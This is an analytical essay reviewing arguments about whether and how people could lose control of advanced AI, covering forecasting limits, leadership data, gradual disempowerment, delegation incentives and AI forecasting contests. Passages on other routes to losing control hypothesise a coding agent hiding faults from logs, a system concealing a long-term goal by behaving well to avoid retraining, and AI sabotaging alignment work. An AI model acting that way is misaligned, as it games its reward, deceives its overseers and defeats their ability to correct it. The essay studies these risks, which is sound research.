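Barak and Edelman begin their argument with prediction. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple ones over a few days, but further ahead the best forecast approaches the historical average, which anyone can look up. They think economic forecasting works in much the same way, and that extra skill helps only with questions that are neither easy nor hopeless.

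If small errors in a forecaster's picture of the world double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days of foresight, because the errors take about ten doublings to grow back to their earlier size. The next thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. Barak and Edelman claim that small details can have large effects in politics and business too, though not that either is chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. If forecasts there follow the same pattern, much greater intelligence would extend them only a little.

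Critics answer that some things, such as economic output and technology, have kept growing over long periods without settling around an average. An agent that gathers money, computing power and better tools will be better placed in most possible futures, and it doesn't need to know which one is coming. Barak responds that simple rules already capture the predictable part of the future, so cleverness adds little. That argument works for foresight, but two sides can follow the same simple rule, such as "get richer and invent things", at very different speeds.

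A system with no advantage in long plans could also just use short ones. An AI might have a 55% chance of winning each small contest with people, such as a negotiation or an attempt to break into software. If the contests were independent and equally important, it would have about an 82% chance of winning most of 100 contests and a better than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001, without planning beyond the current one. Real contests aren't independent, since people who keep losing change their methods or refuse to play. Still, the short-range skill that Barak and Edelman expect AI to have can add up to a long-range result.

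They also doubt that developers could easily train a long-range planner. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and adjusts according to the reward it receives. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching the reward is

(1 − q)^H

If each step has a 1% chance (q) of ruining the attempt, a 100-step attempt succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step attempt succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. Successes that rare give the system very little to learn from. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, avoided much of this problem because a game has few legal moves and a program can replay it from any position.

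This part of the essay looks weaker now, because developers have since built agents that work for long periods. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that the "single prompt" behind it was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted it as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work almost unaided on certain tasks for very long periods. People can still test a finished operating system, so Barak and Edelman would call building one a short-term goal however long it took. The result therefore weakens their argument about training more than their argument about foresight.

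### Leaders are not the cleverest people

If processing information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, companies and countries would draw their leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above average. They take some figures from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men's scores in army entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
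|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The heads of large companies score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and earn three times as much. Given those salaries, Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies are just failing to hire smarter people. They add that success in one leadership job often doesn't carry over to a similar one, as with Steve Jobs at Apple and NeXT.

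But the same table shows scores rising with company size. We should also expect modest averages if leadership depends on many things. Suppose that running a large company depended equally on twelve independent traits, one of them intelligence, and that boards chose people three standard deviations above average overall. Those people would average only 3 ÷ √12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean on each trait, which is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies.

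This model partly supports Barak and Edelman, because it makes intelligence only a twelfth of what a leader needs. But a candidate ten standard deviations above average in intelligence, and average at everything else, would score 10 ÷ √12, or about 2.9, overall, which is nearly as good as the people the boards chose. The dispute is about whether extra intelligence would keep helping so far beyond the human range, and we can't settle that with data about Swedish men.

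Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point about ordinary success. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of world domination. Grace doubts the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much, because human skill varies widely in at least some fields. In chess, for example, AI reached amateur level in the 1950s but world-champion level only in 1997. This is decent evidence about chess, but nobody can measure leadership so precisely, and we don't know how much of the possible range of leadership skill people cover.

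### People with tools against a machine with plans

Barak and Edelman think people would lose control only if powerful AI with long-term goals existed and, in several key domains, "only AIs with long-term goals" were powerful. The second condition matters because they expect people to have AI with short-term goals on their side.

To show why short-term AI might be enough, Barak and Edelman compare an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human manager can follow that reasoning and then check whether market share rises. The AI chief executive would pursue a strategy with no short explanation and no measurable progress along the way, much as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for reasons that lie in an enormous tree of possible moves. The board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible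 boards would do so, and they see little evidence that such strategies work outside games.

Barak and Edelman also rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. People could therefore benefit from a cleverer system's ideas without letting it make the decisions. This argument is most convincing for things like proofs and designs, and less so for strategy, where they say themselves that nobody can judge a plan with confidence until someone has carried it out.

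Chess is a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman concede in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. Their argument depends on business and politics remaining different from chess in this respect.

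Grace also thinks people with tools might keep up, but she is more specific about where they would struggle. An agent keeps its final goal in view at every step, and it can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. She compares people who are good at mental arithmetic with people who need a calculator. Mental arithmetic helps with grocery shopping but makes little difference to a large financial decision, for which anyone would get out a calculator. So people with tools might match an agent on a big scientific project but lose to it when a strategic situation is changing quickly. This exception is worrying because an open conflict with an AI system would probably change quickly.

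### Other routes to losing control

Critics of the essay also objected that it covers only one route to loss of control, in which developers deliberately build AI with long-term goals because it is better at planning. At least two other routes don't require AI to plan better than people.

Suppose a business rewards a coding agent for results, and the agent learns that hiding a fault from the logs earns the same reward as fixing it. Months later, the developers discover some of the tampering and train against it. This might teach agents not to tamper, but it might also favour agents that tamper only in ways nobody will ever discover, which requires them to care about what happens much later.

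On the other route, a system acquires a long-term goal by accident during training. It then performs well so that further training won't change the goal, and this looks the same as genuine good behaviour. Here too the damage could come from short-term skills such as writing software, which the system would use to pursue its hidden goal.

Edelman replied that companies would have good reason to deal with such problems, because a misaligned agent harms its employer much as a dishonest accountant does. He also argued that hidden goals would have to arise extremely consistently, not just often, for long-term AI to be the only kind that could be powerful. The critics answered that much of the harm would fall on other people, as it does with fossil fuels, and that companies could train away the visible misbehaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

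The critics are right that a system could escape control without being a master strategist. They have more trouble showing that the loss of control would be total, because the system would still have to hold out against everyone else and any AI still on their side. But if hidden goals or tampering were common, people might be defending themselves with software that an untrustworthy agent wrote. Barak and Edelman's argument about how much harm losing control would do therefore depends on people having AI tools that are trustworthy as well as capable.

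### Intelligence is not the same as power

Narayanan and Kapoor, then both at Princeton, make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but remained tools. They think debates about superintelligence concentrate on the wrong property and should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

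It is useful to distinguish intelligence from power because the two have different histories. Modern people hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Nearly all of that added power came from knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is another such tool, and that there is no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people working with its help.

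Tools have always made their owners more powerful because the tools did nothing on their own. But Carlsmith pointed out that AI agents can use technology too, so we can't infer from the history of technology whose power AI would increase.

Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument separates two steps by which people could lose control of AI. Its growing capability would give it power, and that power would lead to the loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Those who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capability will bring power, so they work on making sure that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from becoming powerful. They recommend methods engineers already use, such as giving each program only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and building in circuit-breakers.

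On this view, people have to keep AI's power limited. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary commercial caution will do much to limit it. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. The obvious objection is Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a capable system would pay for the paperclips and misbehave only once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect lies. This is a real advantage, but only if detection keeps up with deception.

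Grace argues that people also get their way through money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and that an AI system may start with none of these. It might have no legal rights, its wages might go to its owner, and people might distrust it. She knows of no reason to assume that greater intelligence must eventually outweigh all these handicaps.

She also applies the standard argument for AI risk to companies. A large corporation is far more capable than any individual, seeks power, and has goals that don't quite match the public's, yet governments keep corporations more or less under control. If the argument proves that AI will take over, it seems to prove that corporations should have already. The best response is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or resign. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI model would lack that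 safeguard, so the comparison is least reassuring for the cases most relevant here.

### Slow adoption and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor add that power would reach AI systems slowly, because a new capability changes little until somebody turns it into a product, people start using the product, and organisations rearrange themselves around it. With electricity, this took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station. Factory owners saw little benefit until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines.

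AI shows some of the same delays. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals that used a tool for predicting sepsis found that it missed two-thirds of cases. It had looked accurate in development partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

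If institutions are slow to give AI authority over money, infrastructure or staff, losing control of a system would do less harm, because the system would have less authority to abuse. But slow adoption doesn't limit the power a system could take without permission.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since accepted a version of this point for human attackers. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed with them that AI would affect jobs slowly but was much more worried about safety. They replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their case on safety had never depended on slow adoption, because an attacker does not need to wait for organisations to change how they work. It depends on whether new capabilities help attackers or defenders more, and on how much governments invest in resilience. They admit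 that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that governments have done little so far. An AI system that steals money or computing power would not need to wait for organisations either, so their argument from slow adoption gives little reassurance about an active loss of control.

Their 2025 essay also excludes military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs deeper analysis. This is a large limit, because weapons are the most direct form of power over people and armed forces may have stronger reasons than companies to adopt AI quickly.

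The follow-up argues that recursive self-improvement wouldn't remove many of the limits on AI's power, because they lie outside the system. For example, a model can't gain legal authority over a bank by improving its own code. A footnote concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. The follow-up also says that if the thesis is wrong, it will probably be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong.

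### Two predictions about headroom

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable claim about how far AI could surpass people. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks involve so much chance that skilled people already perform close to the best possible level.

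The blogger Scott Alexander objected that people evolving on the African savannah faced no pressure to become perfect forecasters, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had ended up near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim wasn't about biology. They accept that better polls and training improve human forecasts, and that AI may help with both. But they argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from huge amounts of computation, so experts with fairly simple tools can extract nearly all the useful information in the data.

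This reply makes the prediction more plausible but harder to test. If the human team may use any tool, including the AI system it is competing against, it can hardly lose, so "simple" has to be defined to rule that out. According to the original essay, it also isn't clear how much allowance to make for well-known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Forecasting contests in 2026 have nevertheless begun to test the claim.

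The persuasion prediction is only about getting people to act against their own interests. In some experiments, researchers only asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI system, and in others people could give a £20 bonus to charity. Neither kind shows that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous or ruinous, which is a fair criticism of the experiments. But the condition excludes too much when applied to political power, because a system with money could pay people to help it.

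### What one clever newcomer could add

Grace develops the objection, also raised against Bostrom's argument, that people owe their power less to individual intelligence than to the knowledge they pass on. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob inherited far more knowledge, along with the systems through which people now cooperate. Barak and Edelman make much the same point about Newton, who did not need to be cleverer than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on far more knowledge.

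If that is right, someone twice as clever as anyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, rather than technology that is twice as good. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. A single system somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might speed up such a project noticeably, but we should not expect it to produce new weapons by itself.

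The earlier reply applies here too. Grace herself says that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and at coordinating. Some human knowledge may be out of their reach, such as skills people pick up by working alongside each other, but AI systems working in the same offices could learn many of those too.

Grace's argument is strong when applied to one moderately superhuman system but much weaker when applied to a large population of them, because she accepts that a society-sized group of AI systems could achieve society-sized results. Even the modest estimate of 190,000 copies is more than the workforce of the Manhattan Project. However, much of that workforce built and ran factories, and copies in a data centre would need people or robots to do that work.

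### Tasks with little room for improvement

Headroom also varies widely from task to task. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult. Grace suggests that forks are perhaps 95% as good as they could be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as useful. Some complicated tasks have little headroom too, because the world is too unpredictable for more skill to help much. She also imagines a future in which much better advertising soon meets much better resistance to it, and superb AI prosecutors face superb AI defence lawyers.

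Machines could probably do much better than people at tasks where people use clumsy methods. Calculators are far better than us at arithmetic because they can easily hold many digits at once, which is hard for a brain. There is also room for improvement in work that consists mostly of thinking, since doing it twice as fast can be twice as good. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room above human ability in the areas that matter, though she doesn't think anyone has shown it.

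Competitive tasks, which include most of politics and war, are the hardest to classify because the value of skill in a contest depends on the opponent's skill. If both sides improve equally, neither may gain anything, but a side that is only a little better may win nearly everything. In the courtroom example, outcomes stay the same only because both sides have equally good AI. If one side's lawyer were slightly worse, or secretly working for the other side, that side could lose every case.

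## The case that people would hand over control without a fight

Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI safe by limiting how much power people give it. Other writers doubt that people will stick to such limits, because giving AI more power will usually benefit them. On this view, AI only has to make decisions well enough that people keep letting it, until they can no longer stop. This passive loss of control requires much less of AI than a takeover, in which it would have to defeat people.

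### When AI makes better decisions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a wiki page whose main author is Grace, has five steps:

1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore assign most decisions to AI, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems also take decisions that nobody assigned to them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations.
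4. If AI makes most decisions, people lose control of the future.
5. If people don't control the future, it will be bad by human values.

The page's example is driving, which few people will do once a human driver is a disadvantage. The same may happen wherever people now use their judgement. AI doesn't have to be brilliant for this, since AI Impacts notes that being cheaper or faster might be enough. If a system could run a warehouse only as well as an average manager, but at a hundredth of the cost, the owner would probably use it. So the argument could succeed even if Barak and Edelman are right that there is little room to outdo people at long-range strategy. It also doesn't depend on the active loss described in step 3.

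Step 4 is harder to accept. As the page points out, people already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver who follows a satnav's route still chooses the destination. People would lose control only if AI came to choose their goals as well. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom the page quotes, expected something like this in 2014, when he imagined machines doing nearly all productive work, including management and investment.

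Nothing in the first four steps supports step 5. A future that people don't steer might still go well for them, unless there is some reason to expect otherwise.

### Why institutions have served people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of a January 2025 paper, "Gradual Disempowerment", argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people. Jan Kulveit puts it this way in a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, and expects these systems to serve people less well once human thinking is no longer useful to them.

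A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. It also needs officials and soldiers to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. Companies need workers, who can strike or leave. Cultures have depended on people too, because beliefs that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI does the work, governments and companies can manage without most people's cooperation. If AI also gives the advice, the people still nominally in charge may stop forming their own views.

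People can normally use one system to repair another, for example by voting for redistribution when wages fall. But Kulveit and colleagues expect failures in these systems to reinforce each other, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. They think the result could be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

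Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, since governments pay pensions to people who have stopped working. But pensioners vote, and workers expect to be pensioners one day. A forum post on the *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a different doubt about whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing. If it isn't, some of the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear has already happened, and AI didn't cause it.

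### A firm whose rival delegates

Suppose two supermarket chains each make £100 million a year, and each has an AI system that could set prices, choose suppliers and decide where to open stores. If one chain lets its system decide while the other's directors insist on making every decision themselves, the first makes £120 million and the second £70 million. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, so they are back to £100 million each. Suppose also that the directors value being in charge as much as £10 million of profit. The figures are invented. One chain's total, in millions of pounds, is then:

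| | Rival keeps control | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| This chain keeps control | 110 | 80 |
| This chain delegates | 120 | 100 |

Each chain does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore delegate and end up with 100 each, though each would have had 110 if neither had delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses the same structure to model the choice between checking AI's work and passing it on unchecked.

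The directors probably wouldn't delegate everything at once. At first, their staff might spend ten days analysing a decision and the directors two days reviewing it. Skipping the review would save only 17% of the time, which is hardly worth the risk. If AI then cut the analysis to an hour, the review would take up 98% of the time. A rival that had dropped its own review could change its prices many times during those two days, so keeping the review would put the company at a much greater disadvantage than before.

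Going back is harder still. If both chains have delegated, one that takes back control alone falls from 100 to 80. It may also have to rebuild a planning department whose staff left years ago. If that costs £30 million, its first-year total is 50, much worse than if it had never delegated. Hila argues that switching costs like these can lead even careful users into low-quality delegation.

An outside authority could change the result by fining anyone who delegates without review. With these figures, a fine of more than £10 million would make it worthwhile to keep control if the rival did too, and a fine of more than £20 million would make it worthwhile whatever the rival did. Hila also thinks small groups can often solve the problem by talking, but large ones need institutions. The hardest case may be a defence ministry whose rival is another country, because no authority can fine them both.

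### Delegation at AI companies

AI companies have already delegated a lot of their own work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, separately examines doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff read about 50 of those. People therefore read at most about one record in a million. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that AI leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

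The pressure in the supermarket example exists here too. Anthropic says its agents' sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so the same work could go about five times as fast if the agents never had to wait. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step towards full automation gives a bigger speed-up than the last, so companies that hold back give up more speed with each step. They report that companies expect AI to be developing its successors without human involvement by some point between 2027 and 2028.

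Barak and Edelman doubted that a sensible board would trust an AI's strategy blindly, and so far this evidence doesn't refute them. People at these companies still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. But AI now generates many of the tests for new models and summarises the results, so people increasingly rely on AI for the evidence behind their decisions.

AI companies are also unusual because their staff believe in the product and much of their work is software, which is relatively easy to test. Courts and hospitals will probably hand over control more slowly. People read only a tiny share of the records, but no bank reads every card payment either. It matters more that an AI filter chooses which records people see.

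### A slower and more visible loss

A handover would take years and might make people richer at first, while a successful attack could do most of its damage before anyone responded. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this makes a handover less urgent than a takeover, because people will understand the problem better as it develops, they can use AI to help solve it, and those who are losing power will have a strong incentive to act. That is reasonable as long as acting later isn't much harder than acting now, but the supermarket example suggests that it could be.

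The harm also depends on how widely people adopt AI. Slow adoption is a real, though temporary, protection here, unlike in an active loss, because AI can't displace people from decisions they haven't given it.

People could watch for a loss of control as it happened. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. He warns that millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could leave no human really deciding anything.

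Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, model this mathematically by looking at the minimal groups, those with just enough members to settle a decision. On a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members are enough, so there are ten minimal groups. If three seats go to copies of one AI model that always vote together, those three decide everything. In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal group similarly settles every choice, though the same mathematics would also describe a human dictator.

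Counting the seats held by AI systems would miss some losses of control. Suppose all five members of a committee are human, but an AI system picks the three options they see from a list of forty. RAND calls this agenda control and considers it the subtlest mechanism, because people don't know what the AI left out.

Prosperity could also hide the problem. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents divert some resources to activity that nobody has verified:

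growth of capital = output − human consumption − diverted resources − depreciation

If the diversion grows faster than productivity, the model produces a "Hollow Economy", with plenty of digital activity and perhaps high nominal wealth, but failing infrastructure. In the model's stable version, output grows fast enough to pay for the agents and greatly increase what people consume. People in the early years might struggle to tell which one they were in.

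Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that this would happen quietly. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. People react to what they think a technology means for them, often before it arrives, and he expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major conflict by itself. This seems a strong objection to the idea that people would give up control without a fight, but a weaker one to the idea that they would lose it, since they might fight and lose, or fight mainly among themselves.

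### Taking decisions back

People who delegate a decision usually keep the formal right to take it back, but whoever they delegate to may control it in practice. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that people tend to accept many delegated decisions without checking them, in which case they may be there mainly to take the blame.

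Britain's monarch still approves every new law, but none has refused since 1708. Defenders of the argument use the monarchy to show how a formal power can remain after the real power is gone. The comparison also helps their critics, because English kings didn't give up their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how someone could remain free to ignore an adviser and still lose power to it. His example is a driver who stops checking the satnav because it is usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. If r is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, then after each round

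new r = (1 − d) × r + c × (1 − r)

where c is how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and d is how fast reliance fades. Suppose c is 5%, d is 1%, and the person starts with no reliance at all. Reliance passes 50% after 15 rounds and eventually settles at 83%. If the adviser then stops encouraging it, reliance takes 69 rounds to fall by half.

An adviser that earns a reward for each approving response has a reason to build reliance, but only if the relationship lasts long enough to make the effort worthwhile. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser's best strategy never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. A short safety test could therefore miss the problem. Wiping the adviser's influence often enough removes the incentive, though it doesn't undo harm already done.

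In the model, a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. Real people also use advice to improve their own plans, which could make them more capable. The model also leaves out the fading of unused skills, which would have the opposite effect. It shows how the freedom to ignore advice could become worthless, but not how often that would happen.

### Whom AI would strengthen

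Davidson is not convinced that everyone would lose power. If AI took over all paid work, wages would disappear, but the income would go to the people who own the machines. AI that served its owners could invest their money for them. People with money would also decide which films, news and ideas were worth producing, even if AI produced them all.

He does expect power to become much more concentrated, perhaps among a small number of business owners, executives and officials. But he can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose power too, if they had truthful AI to warn them and only a few dozen people to coordinate with. He guesses that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

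For most people, though, this changes who takes control more than how much they lose. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, imagined people delegating more and more decisions to tools from the top two AI companies, which would give the owners of those companies more influence.

Defenders of the argument also think ownership is less secure than Davidson assumes. Property is worth little unless a state enforces the owner's rights. People who live on investments can't go on strike, and if they lose their savings, they can't earn them back. Culture shapes what people want to buy, so if AI produces the culture, their spending may not protect them from it. Defenders add that an AI system can be loyal to a ministry without being loyal to the minister.

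People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If teams are most efficient when their human members mostly defer to the AI, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still take part in it.

Davidson finds the argument most plausible when AI is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. He imagines customers choosing flattering systems that play down the risks, while more sensible people use less AI and fall behind. He doubts that this partial misalignment would last, because companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. Those systems would either improve it or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which would make this an active loss of control. But he concedes that society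 might know how to build more truthful AI and still choose not to.

### If the decisions are better

Handing over decisions might not be a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI that was more competent than people, and compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. Some evidence suggests that delegation can help. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people cooperated more on shared goods when they delegated to artificial agents, and modelling in which delegation spread influence more equally and satisfied minorities more often.

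Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, also compares people to a child, but draws a different lesson. In her version, an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it, with no trustworthy adult to ask. Interviews and trial periods won't reliably distinguish an honest manager from one who is good at seeming honest. Both comparisons can be right, because the child may well choose a dishonest manager even though a child shouldn't run the company.

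Even with an honest manager, it matters whether people can change their minds. Chin and colleagues don't think people need to control AI directly, but their definition of being in control requires that people can still get what they want and set new goals. People gain control if AI ends a disease at their request, but they lose it if AI would carry on with its plans for the economy whatever they decided, even if those plans are excellent. That loss would matter to anyone who values being in charge, though people who care only about results might not mind.

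## How far AI can outdo people at strategy

People might hand decisions to an AI that was only slightly better than they were, or just cheaper. But an AI would probably need a bigger lead in strategy to defeat people who were trying to stop it. Whether it could get one depends on how predictable the world is and how close the best people already are to the limit of strategic skill. Recent contests between people and AI offer some evidence on these questions.

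### How far ahead anyone can see

A short formula makes Barak and Edelman's doubt about long plans more precise. Suppose a forecaster's picture of the world starts with a small error, which grows exponentially at rate r. After time t, the error is the initial error multiplied by e^(rt). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, so

useful time = (1 ÷ r) × ln(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

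where ln is the natural logarithm. If errors double every month, r is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month. For a forecaster who can tolerate an error of 50%, the formula gives:

| Initial error | How long the forecast stays useful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 months |
| 0.1% | 9.0 months |
| 0.001% | 15.6 months |

A starting estimate ten times better buys only about 3.3 more months, and one a thousand times better buys about 10.

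The formula is only as reliable as the value of r, and there is no agreed value for politics or business. r must vary a lot between questions, since a country's population five years from now is much easier to predict than its government. Some apparent unpredictability may also be ignorance. The Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives the example of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who really understood both AI and economics might answer that with near certainty, because the difficulty lies in understanding how things work, not in small errors that grow.

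Strategists can also make the world more predictable. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes the writer Carissa Véliz, who points out that you can be sure where someone will be tomorrow only if you force them to be there. A company with a ten-year supply contract has less to forecast than one that buys its materials each morning. An AI that already had a lot of power could therefore plan much further ahead than an equally clever one without it. This would help an AI more in keeping control than in gaining it.

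### Planning again instead of planning further

The formula describes someone who makes a forecast and never updates it. Real strategists act, see what happens and change their plans. If errors double every month, a board that reviews its plan every three months lets them grow eightfold between reviews. With monthly reviews they only double, and with daily reviews they grow by about 2%. A system that could rethink its whole plan every day might beat its rivals without forecasting any further ahead than they do.

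AI is well suited to the research that forecasting requires. The forecaster Robert de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One of Preseen's agents read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and monitored Vatican newsletters to answer another.

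AI can also prepare for many possibilities at once. Ten yes-or-no uncertainties produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that asking people to forecast them all would be crazy, whereas an AI would just cost a bit more to run.

But the benefit of speed is limited too. Daily reviews already remove nearly all the growth in error, so hourly ones would add very little. An AI would also have to wait for new information, such as economic figures that a government publishes every quarter. And some decisions are hard to reverse. A general who has ordered an invasion can change tactics the next morning but can't undo the invasion. Speed should therefore help most where feedback is quick and mistakes do little damage, as in much of trading and hacking, and least where a plan depends on one irreversible move.

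### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategy to measure, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup open to both people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in the Cup that ended in September 2026. This was the first time an AI had won the contest, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

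The result is impressive, but a Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part. In the spring Cup, people had come first and second, with Preseen's system third. Most of the systems near the top were specialised. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simpler bot, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news search, came 33rd in the spring among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions.

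Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. According to Metaculus, both teams answered the same 99 questions in the spring 2026 round, and the organisers hid the professionals' answers so that the bots could not copy them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The summer round ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each round, where zero means equally good:

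| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened divided by the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 is roughly what the bots would get by giving that outcome 50% when the professionals gave it 61%, and a score of −0.26 corresponds to 50% against about 50.1%. The professionals' summer lead was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), though that doesn't prove the teams were equally good.

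The professionals still look better as individuals. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. Millions of copies of the best bot, like the army of copies in Karnofsky's argument, wouldn't lower the average as weaker bots did, but they would tend to make the same mistakes, so their combined judgement might be little better than one copy's.

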